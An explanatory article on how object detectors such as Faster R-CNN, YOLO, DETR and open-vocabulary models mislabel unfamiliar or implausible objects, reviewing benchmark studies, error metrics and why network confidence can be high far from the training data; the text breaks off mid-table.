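# Robustness of object detectors to implausible and fake objects, and the role of training data

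## How does an object detector work, and what counts as a fake or implausible object?

An object detector is a computer-vision system that finds and names the objects in an image. It returns rectangular boxes, each with a class name such as "car" or "dog" and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Detectors run in cars, robots and surveillance systems, often on small chips that must process each image in a few milliseconds. Developers usually fix the list of class names before training. PASCAL VOC, a long-standing research dataset of photographs, has 20 classes, and COCO, the usual benchmark, has 80.

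The world contains far more than 80 kinds of object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes training as aiming to make the model locate objects of the listed classes and ignore all other objects and the background. Detectors often fail at the second aim. They assign a listed class, sometimes with very high confidence, to an object that belongs to none of them, or to a picture of an object from a listed class.

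### From pixels to boxes

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is an old detector, but its steps are separate and easy to follow. It first rescales each photograph so that the shorter side is 600 pixels long. A convolutional network, a stack of small learned filters, then turns the picture into a grid of roughly 60 by 40 positions. Each position holds a list of numbers, called features, that describes the patch of image around it.

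The network places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position, which gives about 20,000 candidate regions. For each region, it outputs a correction to the edges of the box and an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains an object. Ren and colleagues define objectness as belonging to one of the dataset's classes rather than to the background, so a lamp-post counts as background if the dataset has no class for lamp-posts.

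Each candidate box gets its training label from its overlap with the labelled boxes, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. In Faster R-CNN, a candidate counts as an object if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The best match for each labelled object also counts as an object, whatever its IoU. The remaining candidates are not used in training.

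Many candidates cover the same thing, so the detector removes duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards any lower-scoring box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. With a limit of 0.7, about 2,000 regions are left, and the 300 with the highest objectness go on to the next stage. When Ren and colleagues passed on the 100 best-ranked regions, the detector's accuracy was 55.1% (in mAP, explained below), compared with 44.6% for 100 regions drawn at random. With 1,000 regions, choosing by rank rather than at random made little difference.

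A second network then scores each surviving region for every class on the list and for background. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, point out that the usual software ignores the background score and keeps only the most probable listed class. The detector can therefore report a dog even when a region scores 0.6 for background and 0.3 for "dog".

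The detector discards every box whose confidence score is below a set threshold. Wu and colleagues use 0.25, the default in the YOLO series. Finally, the detector removes duplicate boxes and returns the rest to the user.

### One stage, two stages, or a transformer

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector: it proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors do both at once. In the original YOLO, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, lay a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the image and predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. The confidence that YOLO attaches to a class is a product:

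score = Pr(class, given an object) × Pr(object) × IoU

The last term is the network's estimate of how well the box fits. If the network estimates a 0.9 chance that there is an object, a fit of 0.8 and a 0.95 chance that any object there is a dog, the box's score for "dog" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The class term has no entry for "none of these", and YOLO learns it only from cells that contain a listed object. YOLO therefore relies mainly on the object term to reject unfamiliar objects.

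Recent YOLO versions have no separate objectness score. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output with four box numbers and one score per class at each of 8,400 locations. A location is background if all its class scores are low. By default, YOLO26 instead uses a second output, which returns at most 300 detections and needs no duplicate removal because training ties each labelled object to exactly one prediction. YOLO26's five model sizes score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) already covers a later version, YOLO27.

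*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector trained with one prediction per object before YOLO26. DETR uses a transformer, a network whose attention layers relate every part of its input to every other part. The transformer takes in the image features and a fixed number of "object queries", learned vectors that each yield either a box with a class or the prediction "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with one query, and the remaining queries must predict "no object". Carion and colleagues note that this prediction plays much the same role as the background class in other detectors. Because unmatched queries far outnumber matched ones, they cut the weight of "no object" in the training loss by a factor of ten.

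DETR was slow. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduced RT-DETR, a faster version that processes 108 images per second at 53.1 mAP on COCO. RT-DETR starts its queries from selected image features, and its training favours selecting features that score well on both class and position.

The designs also differ in how much of the image they use for each decision. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, classifies small regions, while YOLO and DETR use the whole image. Redmon and colleagues found that 13.6% of Fast R-CNN's top detections on PASCAL VOC contained no object, almost three times YOLO's rate, and attributed this to the missing context. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues stress that detectors of every architecture first separate objects from background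 and then pick a class for whatever passes that step. If an unfamiliar object passes, the detector will usually label it as some other class.

The list is fixed in all of these, but an open-vocabulary detector takes its list from the user as text. YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, turns each prompt into a vector, compares it with a vector for each location in the image, and converts the match into a confidence. If the user asks only for horses, a zebra is not on the list.

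### How accuracy is measured

Suppose a detector returns ten boxes on a set of images that contains nine real objects, and seven of the boxes are correct. A box is correct if it has the right class name and a sufficient IoU, commonly at least 0.5, with an object that hasn't already been matched to another box. The other three boxes are false detections, and the detector missed two objects. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, 7/10 or 0.70. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, 7/9 or 0.78.

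Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a threshold by going through the boxes in order of confidence. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the COCO procedure, which ranks the boxes of one class by confidence, recomputes precision and recall as each box is added, takes the highest precision at or above each of 101 recall levels, and averages these values. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) explains.

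The ranking matters a great deal. Here are the same ten boxes, treated as one class at a single IoU threshold, with the three false detections in different places:

| Ranks of the three false detections | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 (least confident) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1, 2, 3 (most confident) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Confident mistakes lower mAP only if the test images trigger them, which they mostly do not. Redmon and colleagues observe that academic datasets draw their training and test images from the same distribution. A high mAP is therefore mainly evidence of how well a detector handles familiar objects in familiar scenes.

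AP is also a poor measure of how many false detections a user will see. Low-confidence boxes at the end of the ranking can add to AP but never reduce it, so researchers compute it with a confidence threshold near zero. Zhao and colleagues measured 52.9 AP for one YOLOv8 model at a threshold of 0.001 and 51.2 at 0.05. A system that runs at a threshold of 0.25 never shows most of the boxes used to compute the published score.

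Sorting errors by type only partly solves this. *TIDE* (2020) introduced a toolbox that does so, and *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji, 2026) lists its six categories: a wrong class, a badly placed box, both at once, a duplicate, a missed object, and a "background" error. A background error is a box whose IoU with every labelled object is below 0.10. Adeniji takes this to mean that no real object exists at that spot, which is true only if the annotators labelled everything. If a white blood cell is unlabelled, a "parasite" box around it is counted as a background error, just like a box around nothing, even though the cell is a real object.

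### Four kinds of awkward input

"Fake or implausible object" covers four situations, and they do not call for the same response from a detector.

The simplest case is an object outside the detector's class list. PASCAL VOC has classes for dogs, cats, horses and cows, but none for foxes, bears, leopards or zebras, all of which Montoya and colleagues use as test cases. If a detector limited to the VOC classes is shown a zebra, the only correct output is no box. Researchers call such objects out-of-distribution (OOD) or unfamiliar, and some call the resulting false detections hallucinations. Montoya and colleagues also consider it hazardous for the detector to output nothing, since a car that ignores an unknown animal may hit it. That concern is fair, but an ordinary detector has no way to report an object that belongs to none of its classes.

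A depiction is a picture, projection, statue, toy or replica of a listed object. Redmon and colleagues, for example, ran YOLO on the people in Picasso's paintings.

Other implausible objects belong to a class on the detector's list but have the wrong material or pattern. A car painted in zebra stripes is still a car, so the detector should report it. Milder cases occur in ordinary data. Wu and colleagues found birds with rare shapes or colours among the PASCAL VOC test images. Filters designed to detect unfamiliar objects often gave these birds exceptionally high strangeness scores, sometimes higher than those of most objects from classes not on the list.

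The last kind is a listed object in an impossible place. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) treats an object as out of context if it does not fit the objects that normally appear together, and gives an elephant in a room as its example. That example comes from *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), which cut objects out of one photograph and pasted them into another. The detector missed the elephant at many positions in a living room. Pasting could also change what the detector reported elsewhere in the scene. As a pasted bear was moved around one image, the detector began to report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone. A pasted animal also has cut edges and lighting that does not match the scene, so it is odd in more ways than its position.

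The detector should report nothing for the zebra, but it should report the striped car and the elephant under their ordinary class names. Making a detector less likely to report anything strange can therefore reduce false detections while causing it to miss more objects it should report. A count of false detections alone will not show those misses.

All of these inputs can occur without an attacker, whereas an adversarial example is a pattern that someone optimises, often pixel by pixel, until the detector fails. Wu and colleagues treat the two risks separately because the defences differ. Training against adversarial examples aims to make the detector resist small disturbances, whereas unfamiliar objects call for a more conservative boundary between object and background. Intent to deceive does not make an input an adversarial example. If someone holds up a poster of a pedestrian to stop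 a car, the poster is still a depiction, because that person has optimised nothing and needs no access to the model.

### The same box can be right or wrong

Whether labeling the poster a "person" counts as an error depends on what the detector is for. Someone searching a photo library for pictures of people probably wants the poster included. In a car's braking system, the same label could make the car stop unnecessarily.

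Published scores depend on a choice of this kind, which is often unstated. Redmon and colleagues counted each painted person that YOLO found as a success. YOLO's AP for people was 59.2 on ordinary photographs and 53.3 on the Picassos, while that of R-CNN, an earlier two-stage detector, fell from 54.2 to 10.4. (The models in the two tests were trained on different data, so the size of each drop is approximate.) Redmon and colleagues took YOLO's smaller drop as a sign that it generalises well, which is true for image search. But a braking system should not react to painted people, so for that use R-CNN, which missed most of them, is the safer of the two on this test.

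How much an error matters also depends on the task in other ways. *TIDE* gives the example of tumour detection, where finding the tumour matters more than placing the box exactly, because a doctor can correct the position by hand. With depictions, however, people disagree about whether there is an error at all, and no accuracy measure can settle that. In practice, the people who label the dataset often decide whether a painted person counts as a person.

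## How often do detectors mistake unfamiliar objects for known ones?

Accuracy benchmarks such as PASCAL VOC and COCO count false boxes around unlisted objects together with false boxes around nothing, so they do not measure how often detectors mistake unfamiliar objects for known ones. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) treated errors on unlisted objects as a separate problem. It called this problem open-set object detection, which means testing a detector on objects from outside its class list.

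Their examples come from detectors trained to recognize only the 20 VOC classes. In pictures containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which is a VOC class, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, reported a cow with 0.77. A threshold high enough to remove these boxes would probably remove many correct detections too. Some confident mistakes didn't involve unfamiliar objects. In another picture, a detector labeled plain background as a train with a confidence of 0.86.

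Dhamija and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects that were absent from its training data. Training can teach it to ignore the grass, trees and sky in its training photographs, but no dataset can cover the infinite number of possible objects. It is also hard to say which objects were really absent, because annotators put boxes only around objects on a fixed list of classes and the photographs contain many others that are unlabelled.

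The common detector designs all have some way to reject objects that are not on their list of classes, but Dhamija and colleagues found each of them inadequate. Faster R-CNN's background score was higher than the correct class's score even for listed objects, so using it to reject detections would discard good ones. RetinaNet gives each class an independent yes-or-no score, and all of these scores should be low for an unlisted object such as an elephant. YOLO's objectness score was high for listed objects and also for many unlisted ones.

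### Thousands of confident mistakes

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched a large dataset for objects that a detector mistakes for known ones. They ran EfficientDet-D7, then one of the most accurate detectors on COCO, on Open Images, whose training part has about 1.9 million photographs and boxes for 600 classes. They looked for detections with a confidence above 0.8 that disagreed with the Open Images labels, either because no labelled box overlapped the detection with an IoU above 0.5 or because one did but had a different class. They found 43,860 images with at least one such disagreement.

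The labels can be at fault in these cases, because Open Images does not box every object. A photograph of a horse and a pig may have a box for the horse only. Five annotators therefore checked each image and decided by majority whether the detector was wrong. They also threw out objects that were blurry, partly hidden or badly boxed, and depictions such as drawings and billboards. This left 7,934 images, or 18.1%. Other annotators then boxed every object in these images that belonged to one of the 80 COCO classes, and reviewers corrected their work.

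If the detector was run on the whole training set, the 43,860 candidates are about 2.3% of the photographs and the 7,934 confirmed cases about 0.4%. The 0.4% is a minimum for this detector, because it excludes mistakes made with confidence below 0.8 and mistakes on objects that were blurry, hidden or depicted.

In most of the errors, the two objects look somewhat alike. The detector mistook a shark for an aeroplane, a coin for a clock, a moth for an umbrella, a skull for a doughnut and a rhinoceros for an elephant. Some errors involved objects on the detector's list of categories, such as a car reported as a motorcycle.

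Lau and colleagues then tested seven detectors on the collection. The last column leaves out detections that fell on objects from outside the 80 classes:

| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on Natural Adversarial Objects | Drop | mAP without unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36% | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 70% | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 60% | 24.6 |
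| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 72% | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 71% | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 70% | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 75% | 26.6 |

(The COCO figures are for its validation images, except that YOLOv3's is for a separate test set.)

The drop for EfficientDet-D7 is partly due to how Lau and colleagues chose the images. They kept only photographs on which that detector had failed, and any detector will do badly on its own mistakes. EfficientDet-D4, a smaller model from the same family, is less accurate than D7 on COCO but more accurate here, as one would expect from this kind of selection. The other six detectors are better evidence because Lau and colleagues did not use them to choose the images. Five of the six still lost between 60% and 72%, so detectors trained on COCO seem to share many of D7's mistakes.

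These drops are not error rates, however. The images are a worst case by design. They also contain few genuine objects, about 1.25 per image compared with 7.4 in the COCO validation set, so each false detection lowers precision more than it would on COCO.

Leaving out unfamiliar objects recovers only 30% to 43% of the lost mAP for six of the detectors. The rest of the loss comes from other errors, including listed objects that the detector misnamed or missed. The recovered share may be somewhat too low, because a detection on an unfamiliar object that Open Images never boxed may still count as an error. The exception is Faster R-CNN, which scores 22.8 without unfamiliar objects, slightly more than on COCO, although Lau and colleagues describe the results as still considerably worse than on COCO.

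They also conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones, despite their higher COCO scores. That fits the overall scores, where the best and worst detectors are only about five points apart. It fits the last column less well, since EfficientDet-D4 leads the best detector from outside its family by five points there. The selection also handicaps the newest model in the table most. The safer conclusion is that a large gain on COCO brought little protection against unfamiliar objects.

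Lau and colleagues attribute the mistakes to gaps in COCO. Its creators searched the photo site Flickr for the 80 classes, and since "fish" is not one of them, the dataset has few underwater photographs. To look for such gaps, they passed images from COCO, Open Images and their own collection through a separate network that turns each image into 2,048 numbers, then compressed these to two dimensions and plotted them. They used Open Images to represent photographs in general. Some regions of the plot had many Open Images photographs but few from COCO, and their own collection was dense there. Three of the clusters they examined contained fish reported as birds, insects reported as umbrellas and vans reported as trucks.

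The explanation is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it. Lau and colleagues chose the sparse regions by eye, and compression to two dimensions can distort how dense a region looks. Many images in the collection also show objects that COCO has no class for, so they would fall in regions where COCO is sparse whatever caused the errors. A stronger test would take all the Open Images photographs, including those the detector handled correctly, and check whether its error rate rises as similar COCO images become rarer. Lau and colleagues also shuffled parts of the objects and replaced their backgrounds, and concluded that detectors rely on local texture and make little use of the background.

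### Near, far and farther objects

To get a rate, one has to count the unfamiliar objects in a set of images and see how many of them receive a listed name. Montoya and colleagues did this in *FindMeIfYouCan*. Earlier work usually reported the raw number of such errors, which grows with the number of unfamiliar objects in the test images. Montoya and colleagues divide it by that number:

error rate = unfamiliar objects located and given a listed class / all labelled unfamiliar objects

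An object counts as located if one of the detector's boxes has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. Only boxes above a confidence threshold count, and for each detector Montoya and colleagues use the threshold that gives the best mAP on ordinary test images.

Montoya and colleagues sorted the test images by how closely the unfamiliar objects resemble the listed ones. For detectors trained on VOC, the "near" images contain lookalikes, such as zebras (similar to horses), foxes (dogs), laptops (televisions) and beds (couches), and the "far" images contain other unlisted objects. A third group, "farther", is for detectors trained on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. They used CLIP, a model trained on images with text, to check that the images in this group are less like the training data. The older benchmark they started from included some photographs that contained listed classes, so they went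 through the photographs by hand and removed these. The resulting benchmark has 7,767 images, all from COCO and Open Images.

Montoya and colleagues publish the error rates that remain after various filters have tried to catch the mistakes. Some of the filters caught next to nothing. Adding the few objects they caught to those they missed gives an approximate rate for each detector on its own, as a percentage of unfamiliar objects:

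| Detector | Near (COCO / Open Images) | Far (COCO / Open Images) | Farther (COCO / Open Images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 45 / 35 | 21 / 13 | 5 / 4 |
| YOLOv8 | 47 / 36 | 26 / 18 | 6 / 5 |
| RT-DETR | 24 / 32 | 8 / 16 | 29 / 21 |

These detectors mislabel between a quarter and a half of the lookalikes and draw no box around most of the rest. In the older benchmark, a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the Open Images photographs.

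Montoya and colleagues conclude that detectors locate lookalikes more easily than other unfamiliar objects, confuse them more easily with listed classes, and tend to ignore objects that resemble nothing on the list. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 fit this description well, but RT-DETR does not, because its error rate is much higher on the "farther" images than on the "far" ones. Their charts don't show this exception because they average over the detectors. The "farther" test also uses different training data, a different class list and a different threshold, so resemblance may not explain the contrast for any of the three detectors.

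Higher accuracy on ordinary images also did not guarantee fewer mistakes on unfamiliar objects. On VOC, RT-DETR scored 70.4 mAP, compared with 54.7 for YOLOv8 and 48.7 for Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR made about half as many mistakes as the other two on the near images from COCO, but nearly as many on those from Open Images.

These rates differ widely from the 0.4% in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, mainly because the two studies count different things. Lau and colleagues used unselected photographs and required a confidence above 0.8 and a clear view of the object. Montoya and colleagues selected photographs that contained unfamiliar objects and counted those objects. Their VOC detectors also could recognize only 20 classes rather than 80. Predicting the number of false alarms from a camera would require knowing how often lookalikes pass in front of it, which neither study measured.

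### Searching for something that is not there

Open-vocabulary detectors can fail on much more obvious cases than zebras, even though they learn from far more varied images and the user chooses the classes. If a user gives Grounding DINO, a well-known open-vocabulary detector, a photograph of a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", it draws a "tractor" box with high confidence. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, measured how common such errors are.

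Ruis and colleagues tested detectors on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, by prompting each detector with one class at a time. For each LVIS image, annotators had recorded some classes that are present and some confirmed to be absent. If the class is absent, every box is a false detection. The false-positive rate is the average number of boxes per absent class, which can exceed 1 because a detector may draw several boxes for one prompt. One version of LLMDet, a detector trained with the help of a large language model, had a rate of 2.4 at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

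Raising the threshold removes false boxes, but it also removes correct ones. To measure this cost, Ruis and colleagues raised each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate fell to a chosen level, and then recomputed its average precision (AP). Here are some of their results, with AP on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Usual AP | AP at 0.05 false boxes per absent class | AP at 0.01 |
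|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (small) | 39.6 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| LLMDet (small) | 46.4 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| LLMDet (medium) | 46.6 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
| YOLO-World | 24.5 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| OV-DINO | 34.9 | 31.6 | 27.4 |

LLMDet is clearly better than OV-DINO by the usual score, but OV-DINO performs more than twice as well when at most one false box is allowed per twenty requests for absent objects.

The usual score hides this because nearly every image in COCO and LVIS contains at least one labelled object. Common training software discards images that have none. But in security or medical imaging, most images may contain nothing the user is looking for.

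Grounding DINO and LLMDet are "early-fusion" detectors, which mix the text of the prompt into the image features before detecting objects. YOLO-World and OV-DINO are "late-interaction" detectors, which process text and image separately and compare the results at the end. In tests by Ruis and colleagues, all the early-fusion detectors lost much of their AP when the threshold rose, while the late-interaction detectors lost little.

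Ruis and colleagues trace the fault to the attention step that does the mixing. For each patch of the image, attention computes a match score s for every word in the prompt and turns the scores into weights:

weight of word j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all words k)

The weights always add up to 1, so the patch has to take in information from the prompt even when no word matches it. If "tractor" is the only word, its weight is 1 however poorly it matches the dog. Adding a word that matches better can lower that weight. With match scores of 0.1 for "tractor" and 2 for the other word, the weight of "tractor" falls to 0.13.

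The detectors' behavior largely fits this account. When Ruis and colleagues added "grass" to the prompt for the retriever photograph, the tractor usually disappeared. Adding more absent classes did not help, because one of them then received the high score instead. The choice of absent class also made almost no difference. Classes that LVIS shares with COCO and the rarer LVIS classes both produced an average of 2.3 false boxes per image. The number of false boxes rose somewhat with the number of medium and large objects in the image (a correlation of 0.34). Ruis and colleagues infer that the detector finds objects of any kind and then attaches whatever name the prompt contains.

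Ruis and colleagues' remedy is to add a few meaningless entries, called attention sinks, to the prompt so that attention weight can go to them instead. The sinks are treated as additional classes, and the software deletes any box the detector assigns to one. This needs no training and only a few lines of code. At 0.05 false boxes per absent class, the small LLMDet rose from 14.0 to 32.6 AP and the medium one from 12.5 to 34.9. At the stricter level of 0.01, the small model rose from 4.5 to 22.3, just under a fivefold gain (the abstract reports more than fivefold for some models). These gains are the best evidence that Ruis and colleagues have found the main cause.

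The sinks do not help every detector equally. Grounding DINO gained much less, from 9.8 to 15.2, and at the strictest level OV-DINO still beat every detector repaired with sinks. The best kind of sink also differs between models. Random numbers worked best for Grounding DINO, the average of all word vectors for GLIP (another early-fusion detector), and a string of brackets for LLMDet. Ruis and colleagues found that 64 VOC images are enough to choose between these options, and that the small LLMDet gained little from more than about eight sinks. Sinks also reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. The small LLMDet fell from 46.4 to 44.8 AP on LVIS, and from 59.0 to 51.9 on POPE, a second test that uses COCO images and classes. Some of the correct boxes it lost already had low confidence.

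POPE also shows that a good result on familiar classes can be misleading. Grounding DINO, which had trained on COCO, kept 41.3 of its 54.6 AP on that dataset at 0.05 false boxes per absent class. On LVIS, which uses the same photographs, it kept only 9.8 of 39.6. It had apparently learned not to output boxes for COCO classes that were absent, but this did not carry over to other class names.

The false detections that remain after the remedy are mostly lookalikes, such as a Labrador reported as a cocker spaniel or an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern. Late-interaction detectors make the same mistakes. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) gives dogs and muffins as another pair that is hard to separate with text prompts, because words do not capture the visual difference well. An open-vocabulary detector without the fusion fault therefore performs roughly like Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8. It can reject most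 absurd matches but still accepts lookalikes.

The fault also matters to researchers who use these detectors to check other models. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), for example, builds a test of whether models that answer questions about images describe things that aren't there. To decide what is in each image, it prompts Grounding DINO with an object's name and labels the object absent if the detector returns no score. Judging by the LVIS results, a missing score is reasonable evidence that an object is absent, but a box is much weaker evidence that it is present, so this method probably labels too few objects absent rather than too many.

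### Confidence when the object is hidden

A robot that has to pick up a can of soup may use its detector's confidence to decide whether the can is visible or the camera should move first. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tests whether confidence is suitable for this decision, using simulated scenes with 3 to 12 other food items in front of a target object. The simulation gives the exact number of target pixels the camera can see, and the paper counts the target as visible if there are at least 40.

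In the broadest version, with nine kinds of target and 720 scenes, the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 52% to 16% as the number of items rose from 3 to 12, while Grounding DINO's average confidence rose from 0.48 to 0.51. At a threshold of 0.35, it reported the target in 94% of the 3-item scenes and all of the 12-item scenes. The contrast was starker in a simpler arrangement with three kinds of target, where the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 100% to 12% but confidence stayed at about 0.40.

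The boxes had moved to the objects in front. In the simpler arrangement, 29% of the confident boxes were on the target when it was fully visible, and none when it was heavily hidden. He describes the objects that received the boxes as belonging to the same category as the target. The detector may therefore be right that there is a can in the picture and wrong only about which can is the target, which is a different error from calling a zebra a horse. The result still shows that a confidence of 0.5 need not mean that the detector has found the object the user has in mind.

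Two other models did better at lowering their confidence as more items were placed in front of the target. The average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2, a late-interaction detector, and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object the user names. But their confident detections also missed the target once it was heavily hidden. A drop in Grounding DINO's reports didn't always mean the target was hidden. When He arranged the items in a ring, the target stayed visible in almost every scene, but the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported it fell from 100% to about 40%.

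He repeated the test on forty clips of real video. In each clip he followed the main object that annotators had outlined, and used the outline to measure how much of it was visible. Confidence tracked visibility better here, averaging 0.73 when the object was fully visible and 0.53 when it was mostly hidden. But Grounding DINO still reported the object in 99% of the 138 frames where it was mostly hidden, and 94% of its boxes in those frames were off the target.

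He attributes the misplaced boxes to other objects of the same category. That fits the three clips that contained such an object, where the box was never on the target in 39 frames. It can't explain the other 99 frames, which come from clips with only one object of the category and where the box was on the target just 8% of the time. Some of the misplaced boxes in these frames may have been loose boxes around a target that was mostly out of view. Others may have been around something else, which would make them false detections of the kind that Ruis and colleagues describe. He does not separate the two, which would be useful because a loose box is a much smaller problem for a robot than a box around the wrong object.

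None of these studies tested YOLO26 or a multimodal chat model that draws boxes, so their rates may not hold for such systems.

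## Why is a detector confident about something it was never taught?

A detector's confidence depends on how it turns raw outputs into a score, and on what it learned from its training images about everything outside the class list. The first factor applies to most neural networks that sort inputs into classes, and much of the evidence for it comes from image classifiers, which label a whole image without drawing boxes. The second is specific to detectors.

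### From raw outputs to confidence

For each candidate region, the last layer of a detector produces one number per class, which can be positive or negative. Faster R-CNN turns these numbers into confidence scores with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of the exponentials for all classes.

Suppose the outputs for a region are 2 for "horse", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cow". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the confidence in "horse" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. If the outputs are three times as large (6, 3 and 0), the confidence rises to 0.95.

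Softmax only compares the classes with one another. It doesn't check whether the region resembles any training example. Outputs of −8, −9 and −10 also give "horse" a confidence of 0.67, because the gaps between them are the same as before. That confidence is reasonable if the region must contain a horse, a dog or a cow, but not if it contains a shark. Faster R-CNN has an extra output for background, but the network has to learn that output from examples too.

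RetinaNet and many other one-stage detectors use a separate sigmoid function for each class instead:

confidence in class k = 1 / (1 + exp(−f_k))

Here f_k is the raw output for class k. Outputs of 2, 1 and 0 now give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and outputs of −8, −9 and −10 give less than 0.001. A sigmoid detector can therefore reject every class at once. But its score depends on how far a region lies on one side of a learned boundary, not on how close it is to the training examples. If a network recognised horses only by their manes, an object with a longer mane than any real horse would score higher as a "horse" than any real one.

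A single score also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited or incomplete training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data cannot remove. A "horse" score of 0.5 may mean that the photograph is too dark to tell a horse from a cow, or that the network had no relevant training data. Manchingal proposes a classifier that assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, so that it can represent epistemic uncertainty separately.

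### Confidence far from the training data

In one common type of network, confidence can approach certainty as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost any input, multiplying all its values by a larger and larger number brings the softmax confidence in one of the classes arbitrarily close to 1.

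The proof uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so its outputs are linear in the input. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of linear regions. Each region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now follow the input as α grows. It moves outward along a straight line, which cannot leave a region and come back, because the region is convex. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the output for class k has a simple form:

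f_k = α × s_k + a_k

The slopes s_k and offsets a_k are fixed numbers, so the class with the largest slope outscores the others by a growing margin, which softmax turns into a confidence near 1. The tripled outputs in the horse example show the same effect on a small scale. The argument fails if two classes share the largest slope, but Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine normal training producing a network where this happens everywhere.

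Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the outputs by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing 6, 3 and 0 by 3 brings the confidence back to 0.67. But this does not prevent overconfidence, because a larger α offsets any fixed constant. Radial basis function networks, an older type, avoid this problem. Their outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, so when an input is far from all of them, every output is close to zero and every class gets about the same confidence. The overconfidence therefore comes from the type of network rather than from classification itself.

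Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on images of random noise, multiplying each image's pixel values by a larger and larger factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three sets of small colour photographs.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and scaled inputs soon exceed it. When they clipped the scaled noise back to this range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. The clipped images are valid, but they are harshly saturated noise that no camera would normally record. A photograph of a shark has ordinary pixel values, so the theorem alone cannot explain why a detector calls the shark an aeroplane.

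The theorem supports even weaker conclusions about detectors than about classifiers. In Faster R-CNN, the class that gets high confidence could be background, which would be the correct answer. With sigmoid scores, all the outputs could fall as α grows, so that the detector outputs no detections. The attention layers in DETR and similar detectors are not piecewise linear, so the proof does not cover them. The theorem does show that an ordinary ReLU network has nothing built in that lowers its confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

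Tests on real photographs are more relevant. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its average top confidence on other images. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal confidence would score 0.10.

| Images | Ordinary training | With noise images added to training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
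| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other small photographs) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet photographs, similar classes removed | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

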